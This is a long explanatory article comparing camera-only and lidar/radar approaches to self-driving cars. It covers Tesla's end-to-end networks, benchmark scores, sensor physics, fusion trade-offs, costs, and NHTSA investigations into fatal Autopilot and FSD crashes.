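Tesla's older system used separate neural networks for different jobs. According to Tesla's AI page, there were 48 networks, which took 70,000 hours of processor time to train. Engineers wrote much of the software that turned the networks' results into driving decisions.

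An end-to-end network replaces that chain. The training procedure compares the network's steering and braking with what a good driver did in the same situation. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how much each weight contributed to the difference, and adjusts all the weights slightly, including those that process the raw pictures. The early parts of the network therefore learn to extract whatever improves the driving, rather than features an engineer chose.

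In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy contrasts end-to-end AI with systems that separate perception, planning and control, and says that it lets the network learn subtle value judgments. For example, a separate perception system has to classify a bag blowing across the road as an obstacle or not before passing the result to the planner, and information about how the bag moved in the wind may be lost in that step. An end-to-end network can use that movement directly.

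The disadvantage is that engineers can't easily tell why such a network braked. Miller adds that rivals can repair one component while Tesla has to retrain everything. The trade blog EVBase reports that Tesla's network can also output occupancy, road edges, objects and signs, which engineers use for debugging but which don't steer the car. If the woman is missing from those outputs, engineers have a good idea of what went wrong, but if she is present, they still don't know whether the driving part used that information.

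A driving system can be trained as a whole and still use lidar and separate parts. According to Miller, Waymo uses errors in the plan to adjust the perception network as well as the planning network, but keeps the two separate so that engineers can check what passes between them.

### Collecting hard cases from the fleet

Tesla's great advantage is the number of cars it has on the road. At Autonomy Day in 2019, Karpathy described what he called a data engine. Engineers find a situation that the network handles badly, collect similar examples from customers' cars, train a better network on them and send it to the cars, then look for the next weakness. The cars run the network that Tesla sends them and upload short recordings that match a request, but they don't learn individually.

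This method works well for cars cutting in, the problem that defeated Dickmanns. Engineers can collect clips from the fleet in which a car in the next lane moved into the Tesla's lane. Each clip shows what the car did next, so nobody has to label it by hand. The network learns which early signs, such as a slight drift towards the line, usually come before a cut-in, so it no longer has to wait for several pictures of a car that is already in the way.

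By Miller's figures, Tesla had collected more than a billion miles of driving data by 2019, compared with about 10 million for Waymo. Most miles are uneventful and resemble miles already in the training data, so a hundred times as much data doesn't make a network a hundred times better. A larger fleet helps because it records more of the unusual miles.

### How well do camera-only networks measure the world?

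In 2018 and 2019, a group at Cornell University published a method called Pseudo-LiDAR. Camera networks were then far behind lidar at locating cars in three dimensions, and most people blamed inaccurate distance estimates. The Cornell group estimated a distance for every pixel, converted these estimates into a cloud of 3D points like the one a lidar produces, and gave it to a network designed for lidar. Accuracy rose dramatically, although the pictures contained no more information than before, so much of the gap had come from the form in which networks received the distances. The estimates were still a problem too, and a follow-up in 2019 corrected them with a few measurements from a cheap lidar.

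Researchers now make most comparisons on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. The recording cars carried six cameras, a lidar and five radars, and people marked the objects in ten categories. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes the scoring rules. A detection counts as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the true centre, measured along the ground, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The main score, mean average precision or mAP, rises when a network finds more of the objects without adding false ones, and is averaged over the four limits and ten categories. A score of 60 doesn't mean that the network found 60% of the objects. Half of the second score, NDS, is mAP, and the other half falls with errors in position, size, direction, speed and other attributes.

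The best camera-only results come from *Foundation4D* and from Xu and colleagues. *BEVDilation* (2025) and *MambaFusion* (2025) combine cameras with lidar, and *Control Your Queries* (2026) combines them with radar. The lidar-only rows are for FocalFormer3D, a 2023 network that *BEVDilation* includes for comparison. Researchers test on two separate sets of scenes, and only scores on the same set are comparable.

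| Scenes | Sensors | System | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Cameras | Xu and colleagues | 59.2 | 65.3 |
| Validation | Cameras | *Foundation4D* | 60.9 | 66.5 |
| Validation | Lidar | FocalFormer3D | 66.4 | 70.9 |
| Validation | Cameras and lidar | *BEVDilation* | 73.4 | 75.3 |
| Test | Cameras | *CAM3DNet* | 57.1 | 64.1 |
| Test | Cameras and radar | *Control Your Queries* | 61.6 | 67.9 |
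| Test | Lidar | FocalFormer3D | 68.7 | 72.6 |
| Test | Cameras and lidar | *MambaFusion* | 73.2 | 75.9 |

Cameras still score lower than a lidar network that is three years older. They trail the combined systems by about 12 points on the validation scenes, and this slightly understates their disadvantage, because *Foundation4D* also used pictures taken after each moment it was analysing. These combined systems may not be the best, since the survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) puts another, MV2DFusion, among the highest scorers.

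But cameras have been catching up quickly. *SARFusion* (2026) lists PETR, a leading camera network from 2022, at 37.0 mAP on the validation scenes and BEVFusion, a combined system from the same year, at 68.5. Since 2022, camera networks have gained about 24 points and combined systems about five.

Most of what remains seems to be a problem with distance. Xu and colleagues' network placed the objects it found an average of 0.50 metres from their true positions, while *BEVDilation* placed those it found 0.27 metres away. On the Waymo Open Dataset, a similar collection from Waymo's cars, researchers often score camera networks with a measure that does not penalise errors along the camera's line of sight. *CAM3DNet* scored 57.6 on this measure and 41.3 on a version that does penalise them. Neither score can be compared with lidar networks' scores on the same dataset, which use a stricter measure.

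Performance also falls sharply with distance. *Foundation4D* scored 52.2 on NVIDIA's own recordings for objects within 64 metres, but 11.2 for those between 108 and 200 metres. A car may need that longer distance to stop on a wet motorway.

### Why a better score may not mean fewer crashes

The low score at long range shows how little a benchmark reveals about safety. At 150 metres, the two-camera formula gives an error of about 9 metres. A network that detected a stopped lorry there but placed it 9 metres too far away would score nothing for it, because the error is over the 4-metre limit. That detection is good enough for a car that has to start slowing down, but it gets no more credit than missing the lorry completely, which could be fatal.

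The scoring also gives a child in the car's path the same weight as a pedestrian on the far pavement, and it treats each picture separately. A car approaching the child takes dozens of pictures, and misses tend to repeat from one to the next, because a dark coat against a dark hedge is just as dark in both. If misses were random, a network that missed a tenth of pedestrians would almost never miss the same one ten times running. Two networks with the same score could therefore hit very different numbers of people.

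The tests also don't cover everything a car needs to detect. The nuScenes rules count pedestrians only up to 40 metres away. A car that reacts in half a second can stop in that distance from about 45 miles an hour on a dry road, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system detects pedestrians early enough on faster roads. The rules also leave out objects that returned no lidar or radar signal, so lidar systems aren't penalised for missing them completely. The ten object categories don't include mattresses or fallen trees.

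The biggest problem is that the test is so small. The 150 validation scenes amount to 50 minutes of driving, or about 25 miles at 30 miles an hour, while human drivers cover about 100 million miles for each death. A network could get everything right in those 50 minutes and still be far more dangerous than a human driver.

### The limits of learning from rare situations

A fleet the size of Tesla's can record events that no benchmark would contain. Elluswamy's figure of 500 years of driving data a day is about 130 million miles if the cars average 30 miles an hour. At that rate, something that happens once in a billion miles would happen to the fleet about once a week.

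Tesla's cars can't upload everything they record, so to find useful footage, engineers have to ask for particular situations or for signs of trouble, such as hard braking or a driver taking over from the software. These signs work well when a person is at the wheel, because the driver's reaction marks the moment and shows what to do. A driverless taxi has nobody to take over, so if its network misses something and the car passes it without a collision, the recording may look like any other uneventful drive.

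Fifty recordings a year of one kind of event is also not much to learn from, and there are thousands of kinds. Miller mentions trucks with unusual shapes, fallen trees and construction equipment, and argues that collecting examples, labelling them and retraining takes long enough to leave gaps. Simulation can create more examples from a few recordings. NVIDIA uses *Foundation4D* to rebuild recorded streets from video without lidar, so engineers can replay a scene from other positions. One recording of a ladder falling off a van could become hundreds of versions, with the car closer, faster or in another lane.

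All of those versions would still involve a ladder and a van. Tesla uses occupancy networks to handle objects that nobody thought to include, but these networks also learn from examples and have to infer from pictures that a space is occupied. Miller objects that lidar and radar can detect a solid object whatever it looks like and however rare it is.

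## What do lidar and radar add, and what are the objections to them?

Lidar and radar can detect an object absent from a network's training data because they measure its position without having to recognise it first. The accuracy of a lidar's distance measurement depends on its timing. A timing error of a tenth of a billionth of a second changes the measured distance by 1.5 centimetres, whether the object is 10 metres away or 100. The pair of cameras in the earlier example was off by about 4 metres at 100 metres.

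Each lidar pulse samples one point. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov told the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2026 that a lidar sends out millions of pulses a second but still resolves less detail than a good camera. If the pulses are a tenth of a degree apart, about 38 rows of them land on the woman in the dark coat at 25 metres, and one or two rows land on the 30-centimetre box that fills ten pixels in Tesla's main front camera at 100 metres.

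Lidar detects dark surfaces at shorter range than bright ones. The returning light is proportional to the surface's reflectivity and falls with the square of the distance, so the maximum range grows with the square root of the reflectivity. If a lidar can detect a white van that reflects 80% of the light up to 300 metres away, it can detect a coat that reflects 5% only up to 75 metres away. That is plenty for a city street but marginal on a wet motorway. Highly reflective surfaces cause trouble too, and Waymo redesigned its newest lidar partly to stop reflective signs from distorting the points around them.

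Radar's special ability is measuring speed directly. Waves that bounce off an approaching object come back at a higher frequency, an effect named after the physicist Christian Doppler. For a closing speed *v* and a transmitted frequency *f*, the change is

$$\Delta f = \frac{2 v f}{c}$$

where *c* is the speed of light. At 30 miles an hour, a typical 77-gigahertz car radar measures a shift of about 6,900 hertz. A single reading gives the speed, while a camera has to compare pictures.

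The Doppler effect reveals only movement towards or away from the radar. The woman is walking across the car's path, so apart from her swinging arms and legs she produces almost the same reading as the kerb behind her. Templeton, in *Cameras or Lasers?*, an older guide to the sensors, explains that the ground, signs and fence posts all return signals as fixed objects, and that most car radars ignored anything stationary, including stalled cars. Radar also measures angles coarsely. Templeton puts the better radars of the early 2020s at around one degree, which is 1.7 metres at 100 metres, or about half a lane. Such a radar may not distinguish a car on the road from one on a bridge above it. Newer imaging radars, like Waymo's, produce a much denser picture.

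### Fog, rain and dust

Fog droplets are roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across, which is much larger than a lidar's wavelength but hundreds of times smaller than a car radar's. Fog therefore scatters laser pulses as it does daylight, while radar passes through almost unaffected. Michigan Tech's *Benchmarking Sensors for Vehicle Computer Vision Systems* gives coarse ratings consistent with this, but they predate the current generation of cameras, lidar and radar.

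| Sensor | Robust to weather | Robust to darkness | Measures speed | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Lidar | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Radar | High | High | High | Medium |

Musk and Dolgov describe lidar's performance in dust differently. In August 2025 Musk posted that lidar works badly in snow, rain and dust because the particles scatter its light. A year later Dolgov showed a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera recorded almost nothing while the lidar clearly showed a pedestrian at the roadside. Both can be right, because particles can degrade lidar more or less than a camera depending on their size, as Dolgov said on the podcast. In the DARPA races, according to Miller, dust from the vehicle in front blocked both the cameras and the lidar of Stanley, the 2005 winner, but its radar could still find metal obstacles.

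A car with a sensor that works in fog also may not finish its trip. Miller describes a Waymo in dense San Francisco fog that found a safe place to pull over and suspended the ride. He considers that a success, since a car relying on cameras couldn't have kept driving at all.

### Combining the data early or late

Engineers can combine sensor data at several stages of processing. In late fusion, each sensor has its own software, which produces a list of objects, and a final step reconciles the lists. In early fusion, one program receives the raw data from all the sensors. Many current systems do something in between. In Waymo's system, as Dolgov describes it, a separate network called an encoder turns each sensor's data into features, and a shared network uses all the features to build a single representation of the scene.

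Weak signals can add up if camera and lidar data are combined before objects are detected. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that a person is standing at a particular spot on the kerb. The camera's dim picture is 20 times as likely if she is there as if she isn't, and a few faint lidar returns are 100 times as likely. The probability that she is there is then 2% based on the camera alone and 9% based on lidar alone. In late fusion, each sensor's list of detected objects might leave her out, so the final step would have no detection of her to combine. If the two signals are independent, a network that uses both multiplies the odds by 2,000 and gets a probability of 67%.

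On the podcast, Dolgov described a Waymo in San Francisco that was edging round a stopped bus when it detected a pedestrian on the far side. It slowed and gave the bus more room, and a person then walked out. Dolgov couldn't believe the recording at first, because none of the sensors can see through a bus. The lidar near the ground had sent pulses underneath it, and the network had recognised a few noisy reflections as moving feet. The network's ability to interpret those reflections mattered most, but without the lidar there would have been none to interpret.

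Combining sensor data early has drawbacks. The data must be aligned in time and position, because a car doing 30 miles an hour moves 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second. One shared network also interprets all the data, so a gap in its training can affect its reading of every sensor's data at once.

### Waymo's argument that weak sensing hits a ceiling

Dolgov made the company's fullest case in August 2026, in a talk at an event run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, which CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* quotes at length. He conceded that adding sensors improves performance "but also means higher complexity", and that people driving with just their eyes are a "proof of existence". He called cameras a reasonable choice for a company that wants to roughly match human drivers or build driver assistance. But he said that for a car that must be much safer than people, weak sensing leads to "a safety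 curve that flattens out way too early".

A simple model shows why a camera-only car's improvement might level off. Suppose the car misses 110 hazards in a million, 100 because its network misreads the picture and 10 because the picture contains no trace of the hazard. A network ten times better cuts the misses to 20. Another tenfold improvement cuts them to 11, and another to 10.1. Progress is fast at first, but better networks hardly help once most of the remaining misses are hazards that left no trace in the picture. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) reports Dolgov's warning that each additional nine of reliability, from 99% to 99.9% and so on, takes about ten times more effort, and that companies that choose the technology with the fastest start may reach a plateau before it is good enough.

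This is a sound argument that a ceiling exists, but it doesn't establish how high the ceiling is. Dolgov showed cases in which a camera was nearly useless, including children chasing dogs across an unlit street and people climbing over a concrete barrier onto a road at night. He also showed a Waymo that had caught a tree branch its wipers couldn't remove and used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. Clips selected for a talk can't show how often such things happen, and neither account of the talk includes the data behind the curve.

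Waymo's August post on its ten lessons also gives no miss rates for any sensor or combination of sensors. It asserts that after more than 200 million miles "the data is clear", and says that lidar provides the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras provide colours and signs, and radar provides speed and a view through heavy rain, fog or dust.

The nearest thing to an experiment is in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that when the company trained its models, visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with one or more of them removed. This is the right kind of test, called an ablation, because everything else about the car stays the same. But Axios reports no figures, and the test may overstate what a car loses without lidar if Waymo removed it from a system designed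 around it. A system designed for cameras from the start might lose less.

Waymo has also built a camera-only driver. For a research project called EMMA, its engineers retrained a model that handles pictures and text to output a path for the car. Dolgov said on the podcast that it drives "pretty darn well" in normal conditions but is orders of magnitude short of what a driverless car needs. He blamed the lack of simulator training and safety checks as well as the missing sensors, so EMMA doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the sensors alone.

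Axios points out that Waymo benefits if regulators and the public accept its standards, because its lead depends on them. That is a reason to want the data behind the claim, though the claim agrees with public benchmarks, where systems that combine cameras and lidar still score about 12 points higher than systems that use cameras alone.

Tesla's own taxi service gives some support to the case for lidar. On 3 October 2026 its Austin taxis began running until 11 p.m. instead of 10, and Musk explained why they don't run all night. He wrote that the main problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, points out that this is a problem of low light and low contrast, and that a lidar works the same at midnight as at noon. A kitten 15 centimetres tall and 20 metres away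 would intercept about four rows of lidar pulses, though the lidar would detect it only if its fur reflected enough of them. Not driving late at night is a legitimate way for Tesla to keep its miss rate down despite this limit, but Waymo can take the business it gives up.

### What a second sensor is worth

People often justify lidar as a backup. Suppose cameras miss one hazard in 10,000 and lidar misses one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors miss one hazard in 10 million, a thousand times fewer than cameras alone.

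Failures are seldom fully independent. If *s* is the share of camera misses whose cause also defeats lidar, the joint rate is

$$P = p_c\,[\,s + (1 - s)\,p_l\,]$$

where $p_c$ and $p_l$ are the two miss rates. With one camera miss in a hundred sharing its cause, the result is about 1.1 in a million. The second sensor is still worth a great deal, since it cuts misses by a factor of about 90, but one shared cause in a hundred has thrown away nine-tenths of the benefit. A lidar ten times as reliable would barely help, because it would only reduce the rate from 1.1 to 1.01 in a million.

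If a car met a hazard of this kind every ten miles, it would miss one every 100,000 miles with cameras alone and one every nine million miles with both sensors. Templeton estimates that human drivers have roughly one accident of any sort per 250,000 miles. The miss rates here are invented for illustration, and many misses by a real car would not cause a crash.

So the effort should go into finding causes that make both sensors fail together. Fog and heavy spray degrade both cameras and lidar because both use light, and a parked van hides a child from both. Radar helps in fog and spray because its waves are thousands of times longer. If it caught nine in ten of the hazards that the other two both missed, the rate at which all three miss a hazard would fall to about one in nine million. Radar can't detect the child behind the van, and no sensor helps if the car detects a hazard but responds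 badly.

According to Miller, Mobileye tries to keep failures independent by running two complete driving systems in parallel, one using only cameras and the other only lidar and radar. Dolgov says Waymo's sensors are "not backups to each other". Mobileye's design protects better against a flaw in one network, while Waymo's is better at combining faint signals, such as the feet under the bus.

A second sensor can also add false alarms. Suppose cameras falsely detect an obstacle once in 10,000 miles and lidar does so once in 5,000. If either one can trigger the brakes, the car brakes unnecessarily three times in 10,000 miles, and a driver following too closely may run into it. Requiring both to agree removes nearly all the false alarms, but then the car misses a hazard whenever either sensor does. With the miss rates above, it would miss 11 hazards in 10,000, which is 11 times as many as with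 cameras alone and would make it more dangerous than a car without lidar.

### What if the sensors disagree?

That trade-off is Musk's strongest argument. In August 2025 Uber's chief executive, whose robotaxi partners all use cameras, radar and lidar, said he thought the combination was right but could be proven wrong. Musk answered, as Teslarati reports, that lidar and radar reduce safety through "sensor contention", asking "which one wins?" if they disagree with the cameras.

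When cameras and radar give different distances, a car can combine the two estimates. Suppose the cameras put a car 50 metres ahead with a typical error of 1 metre, and radar has a typical error of half a metre. The standard method weights each estimate by one over the square of its error, so radar gets 80% of the weight. The combined estimate has a typical error of 0.45 metres, which is smaller than either sensor's. Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur, argues in Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025) that every sensor has a margin of error and that sensor fusion reduces it.

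The method depends on knowing each sensor's error. If the radar's true error is 5 metres but the software assumes half a metre, the combined error is 4 metres, compared with 1 metre if the car ignored the radar. If the software uses the correct figure of 5 metres, the radar gets 4% of the weight, which does no harm and little good. Musk's objection is therefore correct when a sensor is bad and the software underestimates its error.

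That seems to have been Tesla's situation. Miller says that its old radar fed the driver-assistance system as a separate stream with hard overrides, the arrangement most exposed to false alarms. In 2021 Musk's objection was to the radar Tesla had. That May he told Electrek that radar added noise, the same complaint Karpathy made, but he also wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision" and that no such radar existed.

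Musk also claimed in 2025 that Waymos couldn't drive on highways because of sensor contention. Electrek replied that Waymo was already testing driverless cars on freeways with its employees. Waymo later opened those trips to the public. It paused them in November 2026 after several of its cars entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction.

### Tesla's radar, removed and perhaps returned

Tesla stopped fitting radar to the Model 3 and Model Y in the United States in May 2021, and to the Model S and Model X in February 2022. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* noted that the 2021 decision made Tesla differ from most other self-driving projects. *After Model 3, Y Tesla Removes Radar From Model S, X* (Nedelea, 2022) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the American insurers' crash-test body, had questions about the change but was satisfied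 after testing the cars.

InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* relays a Washington Post investigation in which former employees said that some engineers were aghast at the decision to remove radar and asked a trusted former executive how to change Musk's mind. Tesla also switched off the radar in cars already on the road. Nearly a dozen former employees, test drivers, safety officials and other experts described an increase in crashes and near misses afterwards. Their accounts don't include a crash rate, but they offer a rare comparison of the same cars with and without a sensor. The institute's tests can't settle the matter either, since a car can pass track tests and still do worse on ordinary roads.

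In 2023 a hardware researcher who posts as greentheonly took apart a new Model X and found a new radar, according to InsideEVs. The software already mentioned a high-resolution unit called "Phoenix". Miller takes this as a quiet change of policy and writes that Tesla now feeds radar directly into its driving network. But the Model Y with the same generation of computer has no radar, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla's Model Y With Hardware 4.0 Doesn't Include Radar*. Musk has since said that the high-resolution radar "just can't compare" to cameras, "so we turned it off", according to the Tesla news site TeslaMagz.

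Musk is in the best position to know whether his company uses the radar, so Miller's account is probably out of date. Musk's reason is odd, though, because radar that is worse than cameras on its own can still be useful if it catches some of what they miss. Tesla had the radar Musk once said would help and could have run the same ablation as Waymo, but Musk, like Thirumalai, gives no figures.

### Cost, complexity and fleet size

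Lidar used to be far too expensive for an ordinary car. By Miller's figures, an early Velodyne unit cost more than $75,000 in 2007, and by 2020 Velodyne's automotive lidars cost around $500 at production volumes. Rivian, an American electric-car maker, announced in December 2025 that it would add lidar to its R2, and InsideEVs quotes the company's James Philbin as saying that a lidar now costs about as much as a front-facing radar. Dolgov says a decent ordinary car radar costs tens of dollars, and an imaging radar somewhat more.

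A robotaxi carries much more than one forward-facing lidar. Electrek has heard that a complete Waymo, car included, is approaching $60,000, and estimates that it costs about $20,000 more than a camera-only car. Dolgov told the podcast that about 3,000 Waymos drove over four million miles a week, or roughly 190 miles a day each. Over five years at that rate, the extra $20,000 comes to about six cents a mile, which is small next to a taxi fare. A private owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would need nearly 30 years to get the cost per mile that low. The cost objection is therefore much weaker for taxis than for the cars Tesla mostly sells.

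Templeton argues that a company might tell a court it chose a less safe system because the better one cost $100,000 more, but would be reluctant to say so if the difference were $3,000. As lidar prices fall, leaving it out becomes harder to defend on cost alone, and a maker has to show that cameras are safe enough.

Cheaper sensors still add complexity. Every extra sensor needs mounting, aligning, cleaning and simulating, and it can break. Miller quotes Musk as saying that "the best part is no part", because a missing part can't go wrong. But Templeton observes that an obvious breakdown is easier to handle than a missed obstacle. The car can tell that a sensor has stopped, ignore it and pull over using the others, whereas it gets no warning of an obstacle it never detected.

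Fleet size is a stronger objection. By Elluswamy's figure, Tesla's fleet drives about 130 million miles a day, roughly 230 times what Waymo's cars drove at the time of the podcast. If the price of lidar keeps a company's fleet small, the company also has fewer rare situations to learn from. Lidar partly makes up for the lost data, because a car that has it needs fewer examples of strange objects to avoid hitting them. Cheap lidar in private cars would reduce that loss further. Tesla itself was the biggest customer of the American lidar maker Luminar in 2024, according to CarExpert, presumably because accurate distances are useful for training and checking camera networks.

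### What other makers have chosen

Supporters of camera-only driving cite Volvo more than any other case. Volvo had developed lidar with Luminar since 2018 and claimed that it could cut serious crashes by up to 20%, but removed it from the EX90 and ES90 for the 2026 model year. Musk responded, "I did try to warn them." But Volvo told The Drive that it dropped lidar because of supply risk, and Luminar filed for bankruptcy on 15 December 2025. Electrek points out that the EX90 keeps five radars and eight exterior cameras, so Volvo hasn't adopted Tesla's approach. AutoTechInsight's *Volvo pays US$1,900 to Norwegian EX90, ES90 owners over lidar drop* reports compensation of 18,000 kroner for each Norwegian owner of a car with the abandoned sensor.

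Rivian, by contrast, is adding lidar, but the R2 equipped with it won't reach customers until 2027. *Rivian Doesn’t Need LiDAR, and Maybe Tesla Was Right All Along* (Castillo, 2026), written by an owner of two Rivians, argues that cameras have improved so much that the company could drop the idea. Other carmakers are still buying lidar. In August 2026, the lidar maker Innoviz announced that one of the world's ten largest carmakers, which it didn't name, had commissioned it to develop lidar-based perception for highway driving (Leggett, 2026, *Innoviz to develop LiDAR-based perception stack for highway driving*).

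Most companies that remove the driver use lidar. Motional fits its Hyundai Ioniq 5 robotaxis with both lidar and radar. Its chief executive, Laura Major, said that rivals relying on cameras quickly reach "90% performance" and give smooth rides in most situations, but that this isn't enough without a driver, according to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*. Carmakers that sell driver assistance can reasonably omit lidar, because a person is supposed to catch what the sensors miss. Even Dolgov calls cameras a reasonable choice for that product. XPeng's and Volvo's decisions to leave lidar out of cars with a driver at the wheel are therefore weak evidence about whether a driverless taxi can do without it.

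## What have the failures of camera-only cars shown?

Critics of Tesla's cameras often cite two fatal crashes in Florida, almost three years apart. Both cars were on Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, which keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the traffic ahead. Both also had forward-facing radar, so neither crash was a test of cameras alone.

### Two trucks in Florida

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown's Model S was doing 74 miles an hour on a highway near Williston when a truck coming the other way turned left across its path. Neither Brown nor the car braked, and the car ran under the trailer, killing him. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, reported in 2017 that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. The car had detected Brown's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of those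 37 minutes.

Tesla said that neither Brown nor Autopilot had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky, which would make this a failure of sensing. Musk added that the radar's software ignored anything resembling an overhead road sign, so that cars wouldn't brake for signs. The radar probably received an echo from the trailer, and its software discarded it. The Board said that Tesla hadn't designed the system to identify a vehicle crossing the car's path. Mobileye, which supplied the camera software, said that its product of the time was meant to prevent rear-end crashes. By that account the failure was in recognition, because the software could identify the back of a truck but not its side.

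An attentive driver would have seen the truck. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, calculated that it was in view for at least seven seconds. A car travelling at 74 miles an hour covers about 230 metres in that time, and a driver who takes 1.6 seconds to react needs about 130 metres to stop. The Board blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and Brown for relying too heavily on the automation. It also faulted Tesla for a design that let him stop paying attention for so long.

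In September 2016 Tesla responded to the best-known failure of its cameras, the crash that killed Brown, by making Autopilot rely more on radar. Musk said the new version would very likely have saved him.

It didn't prevent a second crash of the same kind. On 1 March 2019, shortly before sunrise, Jeremy Banner's Model 3 hit the side of a truck that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach. Banner had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds earlier, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last eight seconds. It was travelling at about 69 miles an hour, and the limit was 55. According to the Board's 2020 report, the vision software didn't consistently detect the truck as an object or a threat, and the car neither braked nor warned him. The Board again blamed both drivers, and criticised Tesla for letting people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla had told the Board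 that limits on where a system can be used don't apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where to use it.

In both crashes, the car's recognition failed and then human supervision failed too. Lidar alone might not have saved either man, since the 2016 car's software seems to have discarded a similar measurement from its radar. Tesla's later occupancy networks address the recognition problem directly.

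Openpilot, the driver-assistance software from Hotz's company, Comma, now faces a similar inquiry. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that all five cars hit stopped vehicles and that the crashes also injured 11 people. Openpilot runs on many makes of car, many of which have a factory radar, so the crashes can't count as failures of cameras alone until NHTSA establishes which sensors each car was using.

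### Glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) gives clearer evidence, because it relies entirely on cameras. On 17 October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD on had entered an area of poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) attributes the poor visibility to sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the Teslas killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly caused an injury. The investigation covered 2.4 million cars.

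The pedestrian was Johna Story, aged 71, who had stopped at the scene of an earlier collision on an Arizona motorway in November 2023. Video from the Tesla, which Bloomberg published in 2025, shows a low sun ahead and other traffic slowing or pulling over. Glare like that dazzles people too, so an attentive driver might not have seen Story until late. But drivers normally slow down when they can't see the road ahead, and the slowing traffic was a further warning. The Tesla kept going at motorway speed. Its sensing failed first, then its decision-making, and the person supervising it at the wheel didn't stop it in time either.

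NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. The regulator has to complete that stage before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. By the time of the upgrade, the investigation had grown to cover nine crashes, still with one death, and 3,203,754 cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) adds that six more incidents may be related. Tesla said gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying every crash with FSD on, so the true number could be higher.

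In 2024 the suspected defect was a failure to react properly to poor visibility. In 2026 it became a failure to detect that the cameras' view had deteriorated and to warn the driver. Tesla introduced degradation detection software for this purpose when it began dropping radar in 2021. NHTSA accepts that cameras sometimes can't see, and is asking whether the car detects this in time, rather than alleging that a car without radar is defective.

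In the crashes it reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact, too late for the driver to stop. A car doing 65 miles an hour needs about 61 metres to brake on a dry road, and by Schoettle's figures a driver takes 1.6 to 2.5 seconds to react. To avoid hitting a stationary object, the driver would need the alert 3.7 to 4.6 seconds before the car would otherwise reach it.

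NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A camera-only car has to judge from its own pictures whether they are good enough, which is hard because a picture in which glare hides the car ahead can look much like a picture of an empty road. A radar echo from a spot where the cameras show nothing would suggest that the cameras have failed, so a second sensor could help even if it were too coarse to steer by.

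Tesla submitted its report of the fatal crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the degradation detection the next day. The company concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes but not in the other six.

### Would an attentive driver have seen the hazard?

NHTSA's public documents don't settle this for the individual crashes. Two of the nine came to NHTSA from Tesla itself, and the other seven from mandatory crash reports or the press. The descriptions of crashes in the mandatory reports are mostly secret. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that Tesla's crash narratives and software versions qualify as confidential, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on eight reported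 incidents, which Tesla sent nine days before the upgrade. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one of Tesla's 2025 replies was entirely confidential.

NHTSA counts only conditions that the car can't clear, so it leaves out ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can deal with. Fog and dust scatter the light that both eyes and cameras depend on, so a hazard that the cameras missed there may have been invisible to the driver too. But a driver can avoid glare in ways that a fixed camera can't. If some of the nine crashes show a camera doing worse than an eye, they are most likely the ones involving glare.

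NHTSA also says that the drivers may not have known that conditions were interfering with FSD. They may have seen well enough through the windscreen and had no reason to suspect that the cameras couldn't, or they may not have been looking. These explanations have opposite implications for the dispute over cameras, and only video from the cars could show which is right in each case.

### "Radar Saves Us"

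During the first stage of the investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Its existence became public through NHTSA's letter *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026). In the fourth request, NHTSA asks for all related records, including emails and meeting notes about why Tesla's staff wrote the document, technical reports and test records, and for an explanation of how it relates to any design changes. NHTSA considers the document relevant to changes in the degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system.

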